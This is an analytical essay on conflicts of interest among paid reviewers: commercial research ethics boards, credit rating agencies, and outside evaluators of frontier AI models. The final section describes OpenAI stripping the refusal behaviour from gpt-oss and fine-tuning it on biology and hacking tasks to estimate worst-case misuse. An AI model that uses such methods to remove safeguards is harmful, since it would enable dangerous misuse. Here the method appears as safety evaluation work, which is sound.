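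Medical Device Daily (2009) reported that Coast's witness at the hearing called the test an "elaborate scheme" that had needlessly harmed its business. Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies. In April 2009 it announced that it would close once other boards had taken over its work, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

### What three boards can show

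Three boards are too few to estimate how often commercial boards approve dangerous studies. Even if GAO had picked them at random, one approval in three would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent (95 percent confidence interval). The investigators instead searched online and chose three boards with relatively light initial paperwork, and those boards may have been less careful than most. GAO tested no university boards, so nobody knows how many of those would have approved the gel.

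The test also can't show why Coast approved the study. Its members may have believed a forged application, as unpaid volunteers might have done. None of the three boards questioned the résumé or the license, but the other two saw from the same plan that the study was dangerous. Coast advertised the speed of its reviews, and a board that competes on speed has a commercial reason to skip checks even if it isn't trying to please a particular client.

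Data presented at the hearing showed that Coast had rejected only one of 356 proposals over five years, and that its revenue had more than doubled since 2004, to $9.3 million. A strict board can make a bad study acceptable by demanding changes instead of rejecting it, so the low number of rejections does not prove that Coast's reviews were lax.

The test is better evidence about shopping for a lenient board. A sponsor that can try several boards needs only one to approve its study. No rule would have required the invented company to tell Coast what the other two boards thought.

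GAO's investigators also set up a fake ethics board, registered it with the government and advertised "Fast Approval!" online and in newspapers. A real company sent them its plan to add a clinic to ongoing trials involving invasive surgery, and five others made inquiries. The investigators had no medical expertise, yet Kutz testified that they could have authorized the work at the new clinic without registering, because the research was privately funded and involved no product the FDA regulates. The company was ready to use a board with no reputation, although defenders of commercial review often appeal to a board's reputation. The test can't show how many others saw the advertisement and stayed away.

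### The chance of getting caught

Coast went out of business after it was exposed. In the economic models of reputation, a penalty that severe would keep other boards strict if they thought exposure was likely, but inspections don't make exposure very likely. GAO found in 2023 that the FDA completed an average of 133 inspections a year from fiscal year 2010 through 2021, reaching roughly 13 percent of the organizations that run boards each year. At that rate, an organization could expect an inspection about once every eight years. In 2021, during the pandemic, the FDA completed only 20.

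The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees research funded by the health department, averaged seven inspections a year and had three or four people working on compliance. It completed its first routine inspection of an independent board in 2022 and found violations. Its officials said it had been unclear until 2018 whether the office had the authority to make such inspections.

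Inspectors mostly check whether a board follows procedure. FDA inspectors read up to three research plans, along with the board's minutes, membership lists and written procedures. The most common faults in the resulting warning letters and restrictions were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. Coast's minutes recorded a vote, so an inspector checking for one would have found it.

The FDA reached its most serious finding, which calls for official action, in 4 percent of all its board inspections. The rate was 7 percent for independent boards and 10 percent for boards attached to private organizations such as research foundations. These rates are the closest GAO's report comes to comparing board types, but they are a poor measure of leniency because the FDA chooses boards partly by their past violations and volume of work, and inspects some because of complaints. A board with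 poor minutes may also still make sound decisions. The FDA restricted the work of only eight boards in those twelve years.

Federal oversight of research ethics may be weaker now. The health newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills warned that cuts under the Trump administration had seriously threatened this oversight.

### The growth of independent boards

Since Coast closed, independent boards have taken on a much larger share of reviews. GAO reported that they reviewed 25 percent of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021. The figures come from a form on which each investigator in a drug trial names the board that approved the work, so a trial with fifty investigators can count fifty times. Sponsors submit the form voluntarily, and the data cover only products handled by the FDA's drug center, not medical devices. "Independent" here means unconnected to any organization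 that conducts or sponsors research, so the category includes nonprofit boards as well as commercial ones.

To check that large trials weren't distorting the result, GAO also gave every drug application equal weight. An application with one investigator using an independent board and four using university boards counted as one-fifth independent. The independent share still rose, from 28 to 53 percent. The size of the final share is less certain. On the first measure, independent boards had 41 percent in 2020, while university boards had 48 percent. The independent share rose seven points the following year, and FDA officials pointed out that pandemic restrictions had held back research at universities and hospitals.

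WCG and Advarra accounted for about 92 percent of the independent boards' share in 2021, or roughly 44 percent of all the research in the data. Private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, backed both and helped them grow by acquisition. WCG began in 2012 with the merger of Western IRB and Copernicus and bought four more boards. Advarra began in 2017 with a merger and bought three more. GAO counted 31 organizations running independent boards in April 2021 and estimated that 19 of them still ran boards by the time of its review.

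Consolidation leaves sponsors fewer boards to choose from, and a company with many clients depends less on any one of them. But a large sponsor unhappy with one of the two leading companies can still switch to the other.

Federal policy has made each choice of board more important. Traditionally, every site in a large trial obtained approval from its own board, so a board that wrongly approved a trial could let it start only at that site. The National Institutes of Health began expecting a single board for its multi-site studies in 2018, and a similar rule for other federally supported research took effect in 2020. In 2022 the FDA proposed a similar requirement for the research it regulates. A single review avoids a great deal of duplicated work, but it also removes the second opinions that sponsors previously could not avoid.

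### The disclosure rule that the FDA dropped

The HHS Office of Inspector General based its 1998 warning about IRB shopping on "a few situations" that its staff had heard of. It recommended that sponsors and researchers tell each new board about any earlier reviews. The staff objected to withholding the earlier board's concerns from the new one, but not to seeking a second opinion.

The FDA took up the idea in March 2002 with a notice that asked for public comment and raised several practical problems. If sponsors had to disclose only unfavorable reviews, the rule would imply that refusals were more likely to be right than approvals. If they had to disclose every review, boards might have to explain their approvals, which they generally didn't have to do. A new board might also defer to a famous institution whose judgment was wrong. And the FDA would struggle to punish anyone for hiding a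 review it didn't know about.

Some board staff supported disclosure. Helen Panageas of Winthrop-University Hospital wrote that boards were "operating in a vacuum" without it, according to Relias Media's *Under scrutiny*. Two executives at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline objected that nobody had produced substantive evidence that existing safeguards were inadequate.

The FDA withdrew the proposal in January 2006. Most of the 55 comments it had received came from people who had little or no first-hand knowledge of IRB shopping and did not consider it a significant problem. Many worried that exchanging information among boards would cause delays and add work, especially in trials with many sites. OHRP told the FDA that it had no reason to believe shopping occurred regularly in the research it oversaw. The FDA concluded in its withdrawal notice that shopping either did not happen or was not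 serious enough to justify a rule.

The practical objections were reasonable, but the evidence that shopping was rare was weak. A board that loses a sponsor may never learn where the sponsor went, and the next board may never learn about the first, so most boards would have no first-hand knowledge of shopping even if it were common. OHRP could comment only on research that the health department conducted or supported, whereas the inspector general had expected disclosure to matter most for sponsors and researchers who used independent boards. Still, the inspector general had offered only a few anecdotes, and the FDA would have burdened every board to solve a problem that nobody had measured.

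### The case for and against commercial boards

Trudo Lemmens and Benjamin Freedman objected in *Ethics Review for Sale?* (2000) that commercial boards depend on sponsors, and later critics have made the same objection. Three of the 11 experts GAO consulted thought for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve a study, and to do it quickly, to satisfy a client. The rules leave room for this because a board must decide whether the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, and honest boards can disagree about that. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, auditors leaned toward their assigned client when the rules similarly gave no clear answer.

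Defenders reply that commercial boards are faster, and the gap in speed that HHS inspectors found in 1998 seems to have persisted. Two independent boards told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two institutional boards took about 18 weeks. GAO's sample was too small to generalize from, but other sources also describe institutional boards as slower.

Some of the extra time at universities goes into improving a study's design or satisfying other committees. A badly designed trial exposes people to risk without teaching anyone anything, so I'd be wary if a defender of commercial boards called this work a distraction from protecting subjects.

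Commercial boards also try to separate their reviewers from their sales staff. Five of the six independent boards in GAO's sample barred business staff from membership. Some barred members from holding shares in the company or seeing its financial information. These precautions are sensible, but they don't change the company's own dependence on its clients. Some experts also told GAO that there was no good evidence that the practices it examined led to more ethical decisions.

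Members of university boards may have financial ties to industry, in addition to the university's own interest in research money, which Emanuel pointed out. In a 2015 survey that GAO cites, 25 percent of the academic board members who reported a conflict of interest had voted on a study it affected. Twenty percent had not always disclosed such conflicts to their board, down from 45 percent in a 2005 survey. Four of the five institutional boards in GAO's sample excluded officials who raise research money, much as commercial boards exclude their sales staff.

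The institutional boards seem to watch research more closely once it begins. Four of the five in the sample routinely visited research sites or had their institution do so, compared with two of the six independent boards. Two of the other four independent boards relied on sponsors to report problems. However, the four institutional boards that also reviewed research for outside institutions did not routinely visit those sites, so the difference may have more to do with distance than with profit.

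### Boards whose owners invest in drugs

The concerns in 2000 were about fees, but more recent criticism is also about who owns the boards. *How Private Equity Oversees the Ethics of Drug Research* (Bogdanich, Kessler and Singer-Vine, 2025), a New York Times investigation, found that the drugmaker Novo Nordisk had hired WCG, which Novo's parent company partly owned, to review a trial of the main ingredient in Ozempic.

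The reporters counted 17 Novo drug trials that WCG reviewed between 2012 and late 2019, when Novo's parent invested in WCG, and 46 in the roughly six years afterward, a rise from about two a year to nearly eight. The article, which Swissinfo republished, does not give the number of trials that Novo sent to other boards. Novo was testing many new uses for its best-selling ingredient in those years, and commercial boards were gaining work generally, so the increase alone can't show that the investment influenced Novo's choice of board.

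The same reporters found that Advarra had reviewed trials of at least ten drugs in the portfolio of Blackstone, the private equity firm that bought a majority stake in Advarra with another fund in 2022. Advarra replied that Blackstone had never tried to influence a review. In a 2021 filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, WCG denied any conflict of interest, saying it kept its commercial interests separate from its ethics reviews.

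A board that depends on fees wants to keep its clients. Paying boards from a central pool, as Duflo and colleagues paid auditors in Gujarat, would remove that incentive, but a board's owner that has also invested in a drug would still want the drug to succeed.

Both companies also sell other services to the sponsors whose studies they review. WCG now earns more from helping companies run trials, including designing them and finding volunteers, than from reviewing trials. In this it resembles the garages in New York, where the test fee was a small part of what a driver might spend. In its 2021 filing, WCG warned investors that regulators might claim that selling both kinds of service compromised its reviews.

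Several former insiders described what they saw as pressure on the companies' work. John Ennever, a former vice president of Western, said that after a private equity firm bought the company in 2012, it laid off 30 percent of the staff and replaced outside board members with employees. If so, Western gave up a protection that the Canadian for-profit board had cited in its own defense in 2006. Three former Advarra employees told Bogdanich and colleagues that the company set quotas for processing consent forms, and one said editors could earn a bonus for exceeding theirs. Advarra denied having quotas or paying bonuses for speed or volume.

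Lisa Shea, who had worked on 80 to 100 industry trials for a research services company, said commercial boards "very, very rarely ask questions". Advarra said it recommended changes to the vast majority of the plans it reviewed. Both statements could be true if most of the changes were minor.

Former employees may have grievances, and the companies have reputations to protect. The reviews are confidential, so outsiders can't read them to check who is right. None of the former employees in the article describes a dangerous study that a board approved to keep a client. The reporting is good evidence of conflicts of interest and some evidence of pressure to work fast, but it doesn't show how often either led to a bad decision.

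### Harm to subjects under both kinds of board

Critics can point to failures by commercial boards such as Copernicus, which later became part of WCG. Copernicus oversaw research on the antibiotic Ketek. The FDA approved the drug in 2004, and reports later linked it to liver failure and deaths. The board received 83 notices of violations in the research and did not tell the FDA. At a 2008 congressional hearing, its chief executive conceded that the number had not alarmed the company.

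Advarra approved a trial in which genetic tests had shown that 274 volunteers were prone to brain injuries if they took the drug. The research plan was not to tell the volunteers their results. Two of the high-risk volunteers died, and more than 100 others had brain bleeding or swelling, according to Bogdanich and colleagues. Advarra answered that ethics boards outside the United States had approved the same plan. This is a fair reply if the sponsor neither chose nor paid those boards, because the plan would then also have passed reviewers without those ties to the sponsor. The article doesn't say how the boards were chosen or paid.

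OHRP thought a university board had made a similar error. Between 2004 and 2009, researchers at 22 sites tested different oxygen levels in premature infants. OHRP found in 2013 that the consent forms the board at the University of Alabama at Birmingham had approved did not describe all the reasonably foreseeable risks, including a potentially higher risk of death with less oxygen. The infants who received less oxygen died at a significantly higher rate. OHRP put its enforcement on hold while it worked out what "reasonably foreseeable" should mean, and GAO reported that OHRP was still finalizing that guidance in January 2023.

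Cases like these show that both kinds of board can fail, but not which fails more often. Emanuel said in 2006 that nobody had directly compared the two. GAO reviewed 126 articles and interviewed 11 experts, and in 2023 it still reported no comparison of the boards' decisions or of the harm to their research subjects, though it was not searching specifically for one.

Comparing boards by injury rates would mislead, because they review different research. One hospital told GAO that it might send later-stage drug trials to independent boards and keep its own researchers' studies in-house. A board is also only one of several safeguards, along with the sponsor, the researchers and the institution, so a trial's outcome doesn't reliably show how carefully the board reviewed it.

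A fairer comparison would be to give the same flawed study to many boards of both kinds. Some experts have proposed testing boards with mock research plans, much as GAO did undercover. If one kind of board wrongly approved 10 percent of such plans and the other 20 percent, researchers would need about 200 reviews from each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. With about 19 independent organizations left, each would have to review ten or eleven mock plans without realizing they were fake. Even then, researchers would learn little about the market as a whole unless they included enough reviews by WCG and Advarra, which conduct most of the reviews.

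### Proposals for reform

GAO recommended in 2023 that the health department and the FDA bring together boards, researchers, research subjects and others to find ways to measure how well boards protect people. It also asked both regulators to assess each year whether they were inspecting enough boards. The department agreed with the recommendations.

*Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, published by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures in July 2026, repeats the call for better measures. It also proposes federal performance standards for boards, more money for the regulators, and a law requiring boards to judge whether a trial is scientifically sound. Before approving a new study, boards would also have to consider data from similar studies that had failed.

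According to the paper, GAO warned that private equity's emphasis on speed and profit may make boards less attentive to harm. GAO's report presents this as a concern that most of the experts and one organization raised in interviews, not as GAO's own finding.

Arnold Ventures also wants Congress to consider whether accreditation could help with oversight. Accreditation would do little to distinguish good commercial boards from bad ones, since all the major independent boards already have it. Some of the experts and officials GAO interviewed said the accreditor focuses on policies and paperwork and does not audit boards' meetings or decisions.

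Performance standards could do more if someone finds a way to measure performance. None of the proposals would prevent sponsors from choosing and paying the board or require them to disclose earlier reviews.

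## What happened when the rules for rating agencies were changed

Regulators went further with rating agencies than with ethics boards. Between 2008 and 2013 they changed when agencies got paid, who could see an issuer's data and how easily investors could sue. The US Senate also voted to stop issuers of structured products from choosing which agency rated those products first. Each change targeted a particular cause of lenient ratings, so comparing ratings before and after it could have shown how much that cause mattered. But for most of the changes, there is little evidence of any effect.

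### Fees for previews

Before 2008, an investment bank could show a pool of mortgages to several agencies, hear what rating each would give, and pay only the agency it hired. In June 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached agreements with S&P, Moody's and Fitch to end these free previews. According to the press release *Attorney General Cuomo Announces Landmark Reform Agreements* (Mondo Visione, 2008), the agencies would charge for an initial review whether or not the bank hired them. They would also disclose every deal a bank submitted, so investors could see when a bank had consulted an agency but not used its rating.

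The fee was meant to reduce catering. Suppose an agency charges $500,000, roughly the price of a CDO rating before the crisis. Under the old terms, an agency whose preview disappointed the bank could lose the whole sum. If the bank owes the full fee whether or not it hires the agency, the agency loses nothing on that deal, although the bank can still take its next one elsewhere. The agreements may not have required the full fee, since CBS News' *N.Y. attorney general eyes credit ratings agencies* describes the upfront payments as partial. If the bank owed $100,000 for the preview and the rest only if it hired the agency, the agency could still lose $400,000.

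Disclosure was meant to curb ratings shopping, but the press release mentions disclosing only the deals, not the grades the agencies would have given them. An investor who noticed that an agency's rating was missing would have had to guess whether the issuer had found the agency too strict or too expensive. Rhode reported at the time, in *Talk is cheap*, that some critics questioned whether the agreements addressed the real problem, which was that issuers paid for ratings at all.

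The agreements came too late for a useful test. They covered only securities backed by nonprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers), and that market was already collapsing. With few new deals, there were few new ratings to compare with the old ones. The agreements also ran for only 42 months, according to American Banker's *Rating Agencies Enter Into Cooperation Agreement*, so they would have expired around the end of 2011.

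### Opening the data to agencies nobody had hired

In 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to weaken the issuer's control over information. The SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019) describes the resulting program, under Rule 17g-5. An agency hired to rate a structured product must list the deal on a password-protected website. The issuer or its bank must promise in writing that whenever it gives that agency information, it will post the same information on its own website at the same time. Any other registered agency can then use the information to publish an unsolicited rating.

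Wang and Xu's model supports this approach, as does Xia's finding that S&P's ratings improved after Egan-Jones began covering the same companies. But subscribers paid Egan-Jones for its ratings, whereas Rule 17g-5 gave rival agencies the data but no income for analyzing it.

Few agencies seem to have taken up the offer. An industry group told the SEC in 2018 that the rule had been ineffective, because its issuer members reported that very few agencies they hadn't hired had asked for access. Issuers have to maintain the websites, so they have a reason to call them useless, but they should also know how many requests they received. The SEC then directed its staff to evaluate how well the rule was working.

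The rule may have had a different benefit, which was to stop banks from getting a better rating by describing the loans more favorably to one agency than to another. In Inside Mortgage Finance's *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics* (2013), Kevin Duignan, Fitch's head of structured finance, said the agencies now knew they were all getting the same information.

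Some agencies also began publishing unsolicited commentary on their rivals' ratings, according to *SEC Issues Annual Staff Reports on Credit Rating Agencies*. Commentary presumably costs less to produce than a full rating, and it can still embarrass an agency that has been too generous. But Morningstar Credit Ratings, a smaller competitor of the big three, said that ratings shopping was "alive and well" and that issuers still tightly controlled the selection of agencies. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Rule Ineffective Against Rating Shopping, CRAs Standing Firm on Rating Methodologies* reported that, according to Morningstar, the agencies had not so far lowered their standards in response.

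### Senator Franken's assignment board

The most ambitious proposal would have stopped issuers from choosing their first agency. Senator Al Franken of Minnesota was its main supporter, and the Senate passed it in May 2010 in its version of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that followed the crisis. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) reprints the Senate's text.

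The SEC would have created a Credit Rating Agency Board on which representatives of investors held a majority. Issuers, rating agencies and independent members would each have had at least one seat. Agencies would have applied to the Board for permission to rate particular categories of structured product. Issuers would have had to request an initial rating from the Board rather than directly from an agency. The Board would then have picked the agency, and could not have considered which one the issuer preferred.

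The text let the Board choose the selection method but required it to consider a lottery and a rotation. At least once a year, the Board would have evaluated how each agency's rated products had performed and how its accuracy compared with its competitors'. It could then have given more assignments to agencies with better records. An agency could have refused an assignment, but only with a written explanation that would later become public.

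Issuers would still have paid for the ratings. The agencies would have set their own fees, which had to be reasonable, unless the Board decided it needed to regulate fees. In Gujarat, by contrast, a central pool paid the auditors. But paying an agency gives an issuer little influence if the issuer can't choose the agency, since one that disappointed the issuer would be as likely to get its next deal as one that pleased it.

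Under the proposal, issuers could still have shopped for ratings, because once they had the assigned rating they could have bought others from agencies of their choice. Most AAA-rated CDO debt before the crisis carried two ratings, so issuers could have kept shopping for the second. Investors would have known which rating was assigned and which the issuer had chosen, because issuers would have had to say so whenever they discussed a rating in public.

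Rewarding accuracy would also have been difficult. Structured products can take years to fail, so an agency would have had almost no record on a new product when the Board most needed one. Simply counting failures among highly rated products would have rewarded agencies for being too strict, so the Board would also have needed to penalize ratings that were too low.

### Why issuers still choose and pay

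Congress left the board out of the final Act, which President Obama signed in July 2010, and told the SEC to study the idea first. The study had to cover how such a system would set and pay fees, whether it would be constitutional, and whether it would create moral hazard, for instance by leading investors to believe that the government stood behind the ratings. The Senate had tried to prevent that belief by requiring every assigned rating to carry a disclaimer that no federal agency had approved it.

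The Act also directed the SEC, after the study, to set up a system that prevented issuers of structured products from choosing the agency for the initial rating, and to use the Senate's version unless it found a better one. But the SEC had to do this only as it judged "necessary or appropriate" for the public interest or the protection of investors, so it could choose to do nothing. FindLaw's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* shows that the instruction was still in the US Code in 2024.

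The study, the SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings*, appeared in December 2012, five months after the deadline. SEC staff wrote it, and the commissioners expressed no view on it. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff set out the costs and benefits of three options: assigning agencies, modifying Rule 17g-5, and finding other ways to pay for ratings. The only next step they recommended was a roundtable where supporters and critics could discuss the options.

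The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013. One panel discussed how well the existing rule encouraged unsolicited ratings, and another discussed alternatives to the issuer-pays model, according to the SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable* page. The SEC did not set up an assignment system afterward, so issuers continued to choose and pay their agencies.

Any such system would have been awkward to run because three agencies dominated the industry. The SEC estimated in 2011 that S&P, Moody's and Fitch had produced about 94 percent of outstanding structured-product ratings. Five other agencies were registered to rate asset-backed securities. A lottery with equal odds would have sent five-eighths of the work to those five, which had produced about 6 percent of the existing ratings. If the Board had instead adjusted the odds for each agency's capacity, the three agencies that had rated the failed CDOs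 would have kept most of the business.

The alternatives also had practical problems. The SEC sought comment on one that would have required anyone who held a rated structured product and recorded it in an audited financial statement to pay for the rating. Auditors would have checked that they paid. This would have addressed the free-riding that weakened the investor-pays model in the 1970s, but agencies would have needed contracts with every such holder.

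### Liability and rotation

The Dodd-Frank Act also made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies. Investors are much more likely to sue over a rating that was too high than one that was too low, so an agency that fears lawsuits can protect itself by lowering all its ratings, without becoming any better at telling good bonds from bad.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) studied corporate bonds in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*. They found that after the Act, agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings about companies that did not default, and investors learned less from their downgrades. They found no evidence that ratings had become more accurate. If inflation had been the only problem, lowering the ratings should have made them more accurate. However, corporate ratings had little inflation to begin with, so the result doesn't show what liability would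 do in a market where inflation was severe.

A 2013 European Union regulation introduced limited rotation. It generally barred an agency from rating new resecuritizations of the same originator's assets for more than four years. A resecuritization is a structured product built from other structured products, like many of the CDOs that failed. Rotation reduces the future income an agency can expect from any one client, which weakens its incentive to please that client. But the issuer still chooses the next agency and may avoid one known for strictness. Gujarat's old audit system also had a three-year limit, and its auditors still filed false reports. The European rule is an even weaker test of rotation, because it covered a type of product that had largely gone out of favor after the crisis.

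### Settlements years after the ratings

The largest penalties came from lawsuits and investigations over ratings issued before the crisis. S&P agreed in February 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle with the US Justice Department, and Moody's settled for $864 million in January 2017, according to *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, *Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis*, 2025). Both agencies acknowledged that they had not followed their own standards when rating structured products and renewed their commitment to the quality of their ratings.

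The penalties were large but slow to arrive. Connecticut was the first state to sue Moody's, in 2010, but had to wait until 2017 for its $31.5 million share of the settlement, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Jepsen Leads Multistate Coalition in $863M State-Federal Settlement with Moody's* (2017). For a company that discounts future costs by 8 percent a year, a penalty of $864 million due in ten years is equivalent to paying about $400 million today. The delay matters even more for individual managers, because one who earned a bonus on a deal in 2006 could easily have left before the company paid the penalty.

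### Whether agencies still favor their clients

Herpfer and Maturana tested whether agencies behaved differently after the crisis and after S&P's settlement. They studied company loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating, because the markets where ratings had been most inflated, those for CDOs and mortgage securities without government backing, had virtually disappeared.

Disney took out a $2.25 billion credit line of this kind in 2005. Its interest rate stayed the same if S&P downgraded the company from A+ to A, but a further downgrade to A− raised it by 0.01 percentage points. If Disney had drawn the full amount, the second downgrade would have cost it $225,000 a year. An agency that considered only Disney's finances would have ignored this cost.

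The study covered 1,988 loans to 510 companies between 2000 and 2016. In an average quarter, agencies downgraded about 26 borrowers in every thousand. When a downgrade would have raised the borrower's interest rate by one standard deviation more than usual, they downgraded about 19 in every thousand, or 26 percent fewer. Among borrowers that agencies eventually downgraded, the downgrade came about 155 days later when it would raise the interest rate by that same extra amount.

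Companies with good prospects might choose loans that become much more expensive after a downgrade, which would make downgrades of these companies rarer even if the agencies showed no favoritism. Herpfer and Maturana therefore also compared the same loan at different times, as the borrower moved between grades where the next downgrade would cost it little and grades where it would cost a lot. The effect was larger in this comparison. They found no such effect for loans whose interest rate depended on accounting ratios, where a downgrade doesn't directly raise the borrower's costs.

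When commodity prices fell by half between mid-2014 and the end of 2015, oil and mining companies could hardly hide the bad news. Even then, the agencies' downgrades were concentrated among the affected companies that had less to lose from them. This suggests that the pattern isn't only due to companies hiding bad news when a downgrade would be expensive.

The study is better evidence that agencies considered what a downgrade would cost their clients than that their ratings became inaccurate, let alone misled investors by a particular amount. A delayed downgrade inflates a rating only if the company deserved the downgrade. Among companies with the same rating, those with more to lose from a downgrade appeared closer to default on a standard measure, but the difference was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis.

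Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the agencies' reluctance to issue costly downgrades weakened after 2008 or after S&P's settlement. The 2008 comparison is more informative because it covers many years before and after. Only seven quarters of data follow the settlement, and downgrades are so rare that the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. The study also can't show whether the settlements improved ratings of structured products, which were the subject of the lawsuits, but Herpfer and Maturana cite more recent SEC allegations that catering had resurfaced as the market for mortgage securities recovered.

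Banks that made these loans seem to have understood the problem, since they charged the same borrower a slightly higher margin over the benchmark interest rate on loans with costlier downgrades. The difference was about 0.04 percentage points, or 6 percent of the average margin. Investors who later bought the loans seem to have demanded less compensation. But Herpfer and Maturana had resale prices for only 75 loans and call this part of their analysis mostly descriptive.

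Novo's master's thesis, *Credit Rating Inflation in the Post-Financial Crisis Era* (2021), was more reassuring. It compared S&P's ratings of 3,809 US corporate bonds with those of Egan-Jones between June 2013 and June 2018, and found that S&P was no more generous on average. For 1,754 of the bonds, though, S&P's rating was higher than Egan-Jones's at least once. S&P's ratings also became more generous relative to Egan-Jones's over the five years, and riskier bonds were more likely to benefit. Investors did not seem to notice either pattern, judging by the bonds' yields.

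The two studies are compatible. An agency could be as strict as Egan-Jones on average and still hesitate over the downgrades that would cost its clients most. Egan-Jones is also an imperfect standard, because its own ratings may favor investors and its presence may have made S&P stricter. Qin and Zhou also found no consistent difference between issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings. Together, the evidence suggests that corporate ratings since the crisis have generally not been inflated much, but that agencies still show some favoritism when a client has a lot to lose.

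### Reforms that arrived together

Even a clear improvement in ratings after 2008 would have been hard to attribute to any one reform. The SEC adopted several new rules for the agencies between December 2008 and September 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation*. The New York agreements were taking effect in the same period, and the Dodd-Frank Act soon increased the agencies' liability and created an SEC office to oversee them. If mortgage securities rated in 2013 performed better than those rated in 2006, the reason could be any of these changes, the agencies' new models, or more careful mortgage lending.

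The market had also shrunk, and only the safest deals may have found buyers after 2008. An agency has little reason to be lenient about a deal that deserves its AAA, so good results from those years are weak evidence of what the same agency would do when banks were again competing to sell riskier products. The underlying incentive remained. Several years after the crisis, SEC examiners reported that at least one agency did not do enough to keep business and market-share concerns from influencing how it developed its rating methods.

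Franken's board could have produced much better evidence if it had assigned agencies by lottery and issuers had still chosen their own for additional ratings. Many deals would then have carried one rating from an assigned agency and one from an agency the issuer chose. Economists could have compared the two ratings on each deal and seen which proved too high.

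## What published AI evaluations show about who reviews and who pays

AI developers often publish a *system card* with a new model, a report on the model's abilities and risks that cites the tests behind it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) lists all 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards for the most advanced models, and links each one to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders.

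Developers ran 68 percent of the evaluations themselves, and outsiders ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per card. The same outside groups appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. The rest of the funding comes largely from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and is more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

The map can include only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. If a developer secretly paid an evaluator, the evaluator would look independent, so the true number with developer money could be higher. The map also starts from the evaluations that developers chose to cite, so it would omit a test that a developer commissioned but left out of the card, just as data on published bond ratings omit the ratings that issuers dropped. A count also gives a short quiz the same weight as a month-long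 investigation.

### What evaluators receive from developers

Developers usually decide whether an outside evaluation happens. Outside evaluations typically happen when a company opts in, or when it commissions and pays for them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says its members use outside assessment "where appropriate".

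*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how OpenAI compensates its outside assessors. OpenAI offers all of them direct payment, credits for using its models, or both. Some decline, though OpenAI doesn't name them. OpenAI promises that payment never depends on the result, and the ethics board company WCG makes a similar promise. Under either promise, a harsh reviewer could still lose later work.

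Credits differ from fees because an evaluator that spends them all on expensive tests, such as running a model on long tasks many times, is no richer afterward. Credits are worth more to the evaluator if it can also use them for its other research. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an early statement about METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, acknowledged that several developers had given METR credits to support its evaluation research. They had also given it access that the public didn't have, without formally committing to continue it.

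That access may matter more to an evaluator than money does. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so losing one developer's fee would probably not endanger it. But only a few companies build the most advanced models. Four developers took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and each let METR study its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. If one had withdrawn, METR would have lost a quarter of the exercise. According to the economic models, a reviewer with four equal clients has a strong incentive to please each of them, and the incentive could be similar when the clients supply access instead of income. However, a developer that shut METR out after a critical report would attract suspicion.

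A government institute doesn't need a developer's money but may still need its cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is publicly funded, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that it has built one of the world's largest teams for testing AI safety. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but a company that can decline a public review still has power over who reviews its models.

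A developer's power over publication doesn't depend much on whether the evaluator is a charity or a business. OpenAI gives three examples of reports it reviewed for confidentiality and accuracy before publication, from METR, the research group Apollo Research, and the commercial security firm Irregular. Excerpts from its contracts show that assessors need written approval before publishing anything about an unreleased model. One excerpt lets researchers publish results from a generally available version without approval, so OpenAI's control is greatest before release, when a warning would be most useful.

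Another excerpt makes the agreement's own terms confidential. An evaluator bound by that clause couldn't reveal its fee without OpenAI's consent, which helps explain how a map of disclosed funding could be incomplete.

### The outside review of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models and reported that the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, did not reach OpenAI's thresholds for "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. But anyone who downloads the model can retrain it, so its behavior at release is weak evidence of what an attacker could train it to do.

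OpenAI therefore modified the model as an attacker might, a process it called *malicious fine-tuning*. It removed the model's tendency to refuse, trained it further on biology and hacking tasks, and gave it tools such as a web browser. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), the retrained versions scored below o3, an OpenAI model with closed weights that was below the High threshold. On tests of biological risk, they did about as well as the best open-weight models already available, or slightly better.

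OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review its methods and results, but not to repeat the experiments. It said that few groups outside the major developers have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat them. That explanation is plausible, and a review of methods can catch serious mistakes, but such a review is a weaker check than the one in Gujarat, where a second team took its own samples from the same factories.

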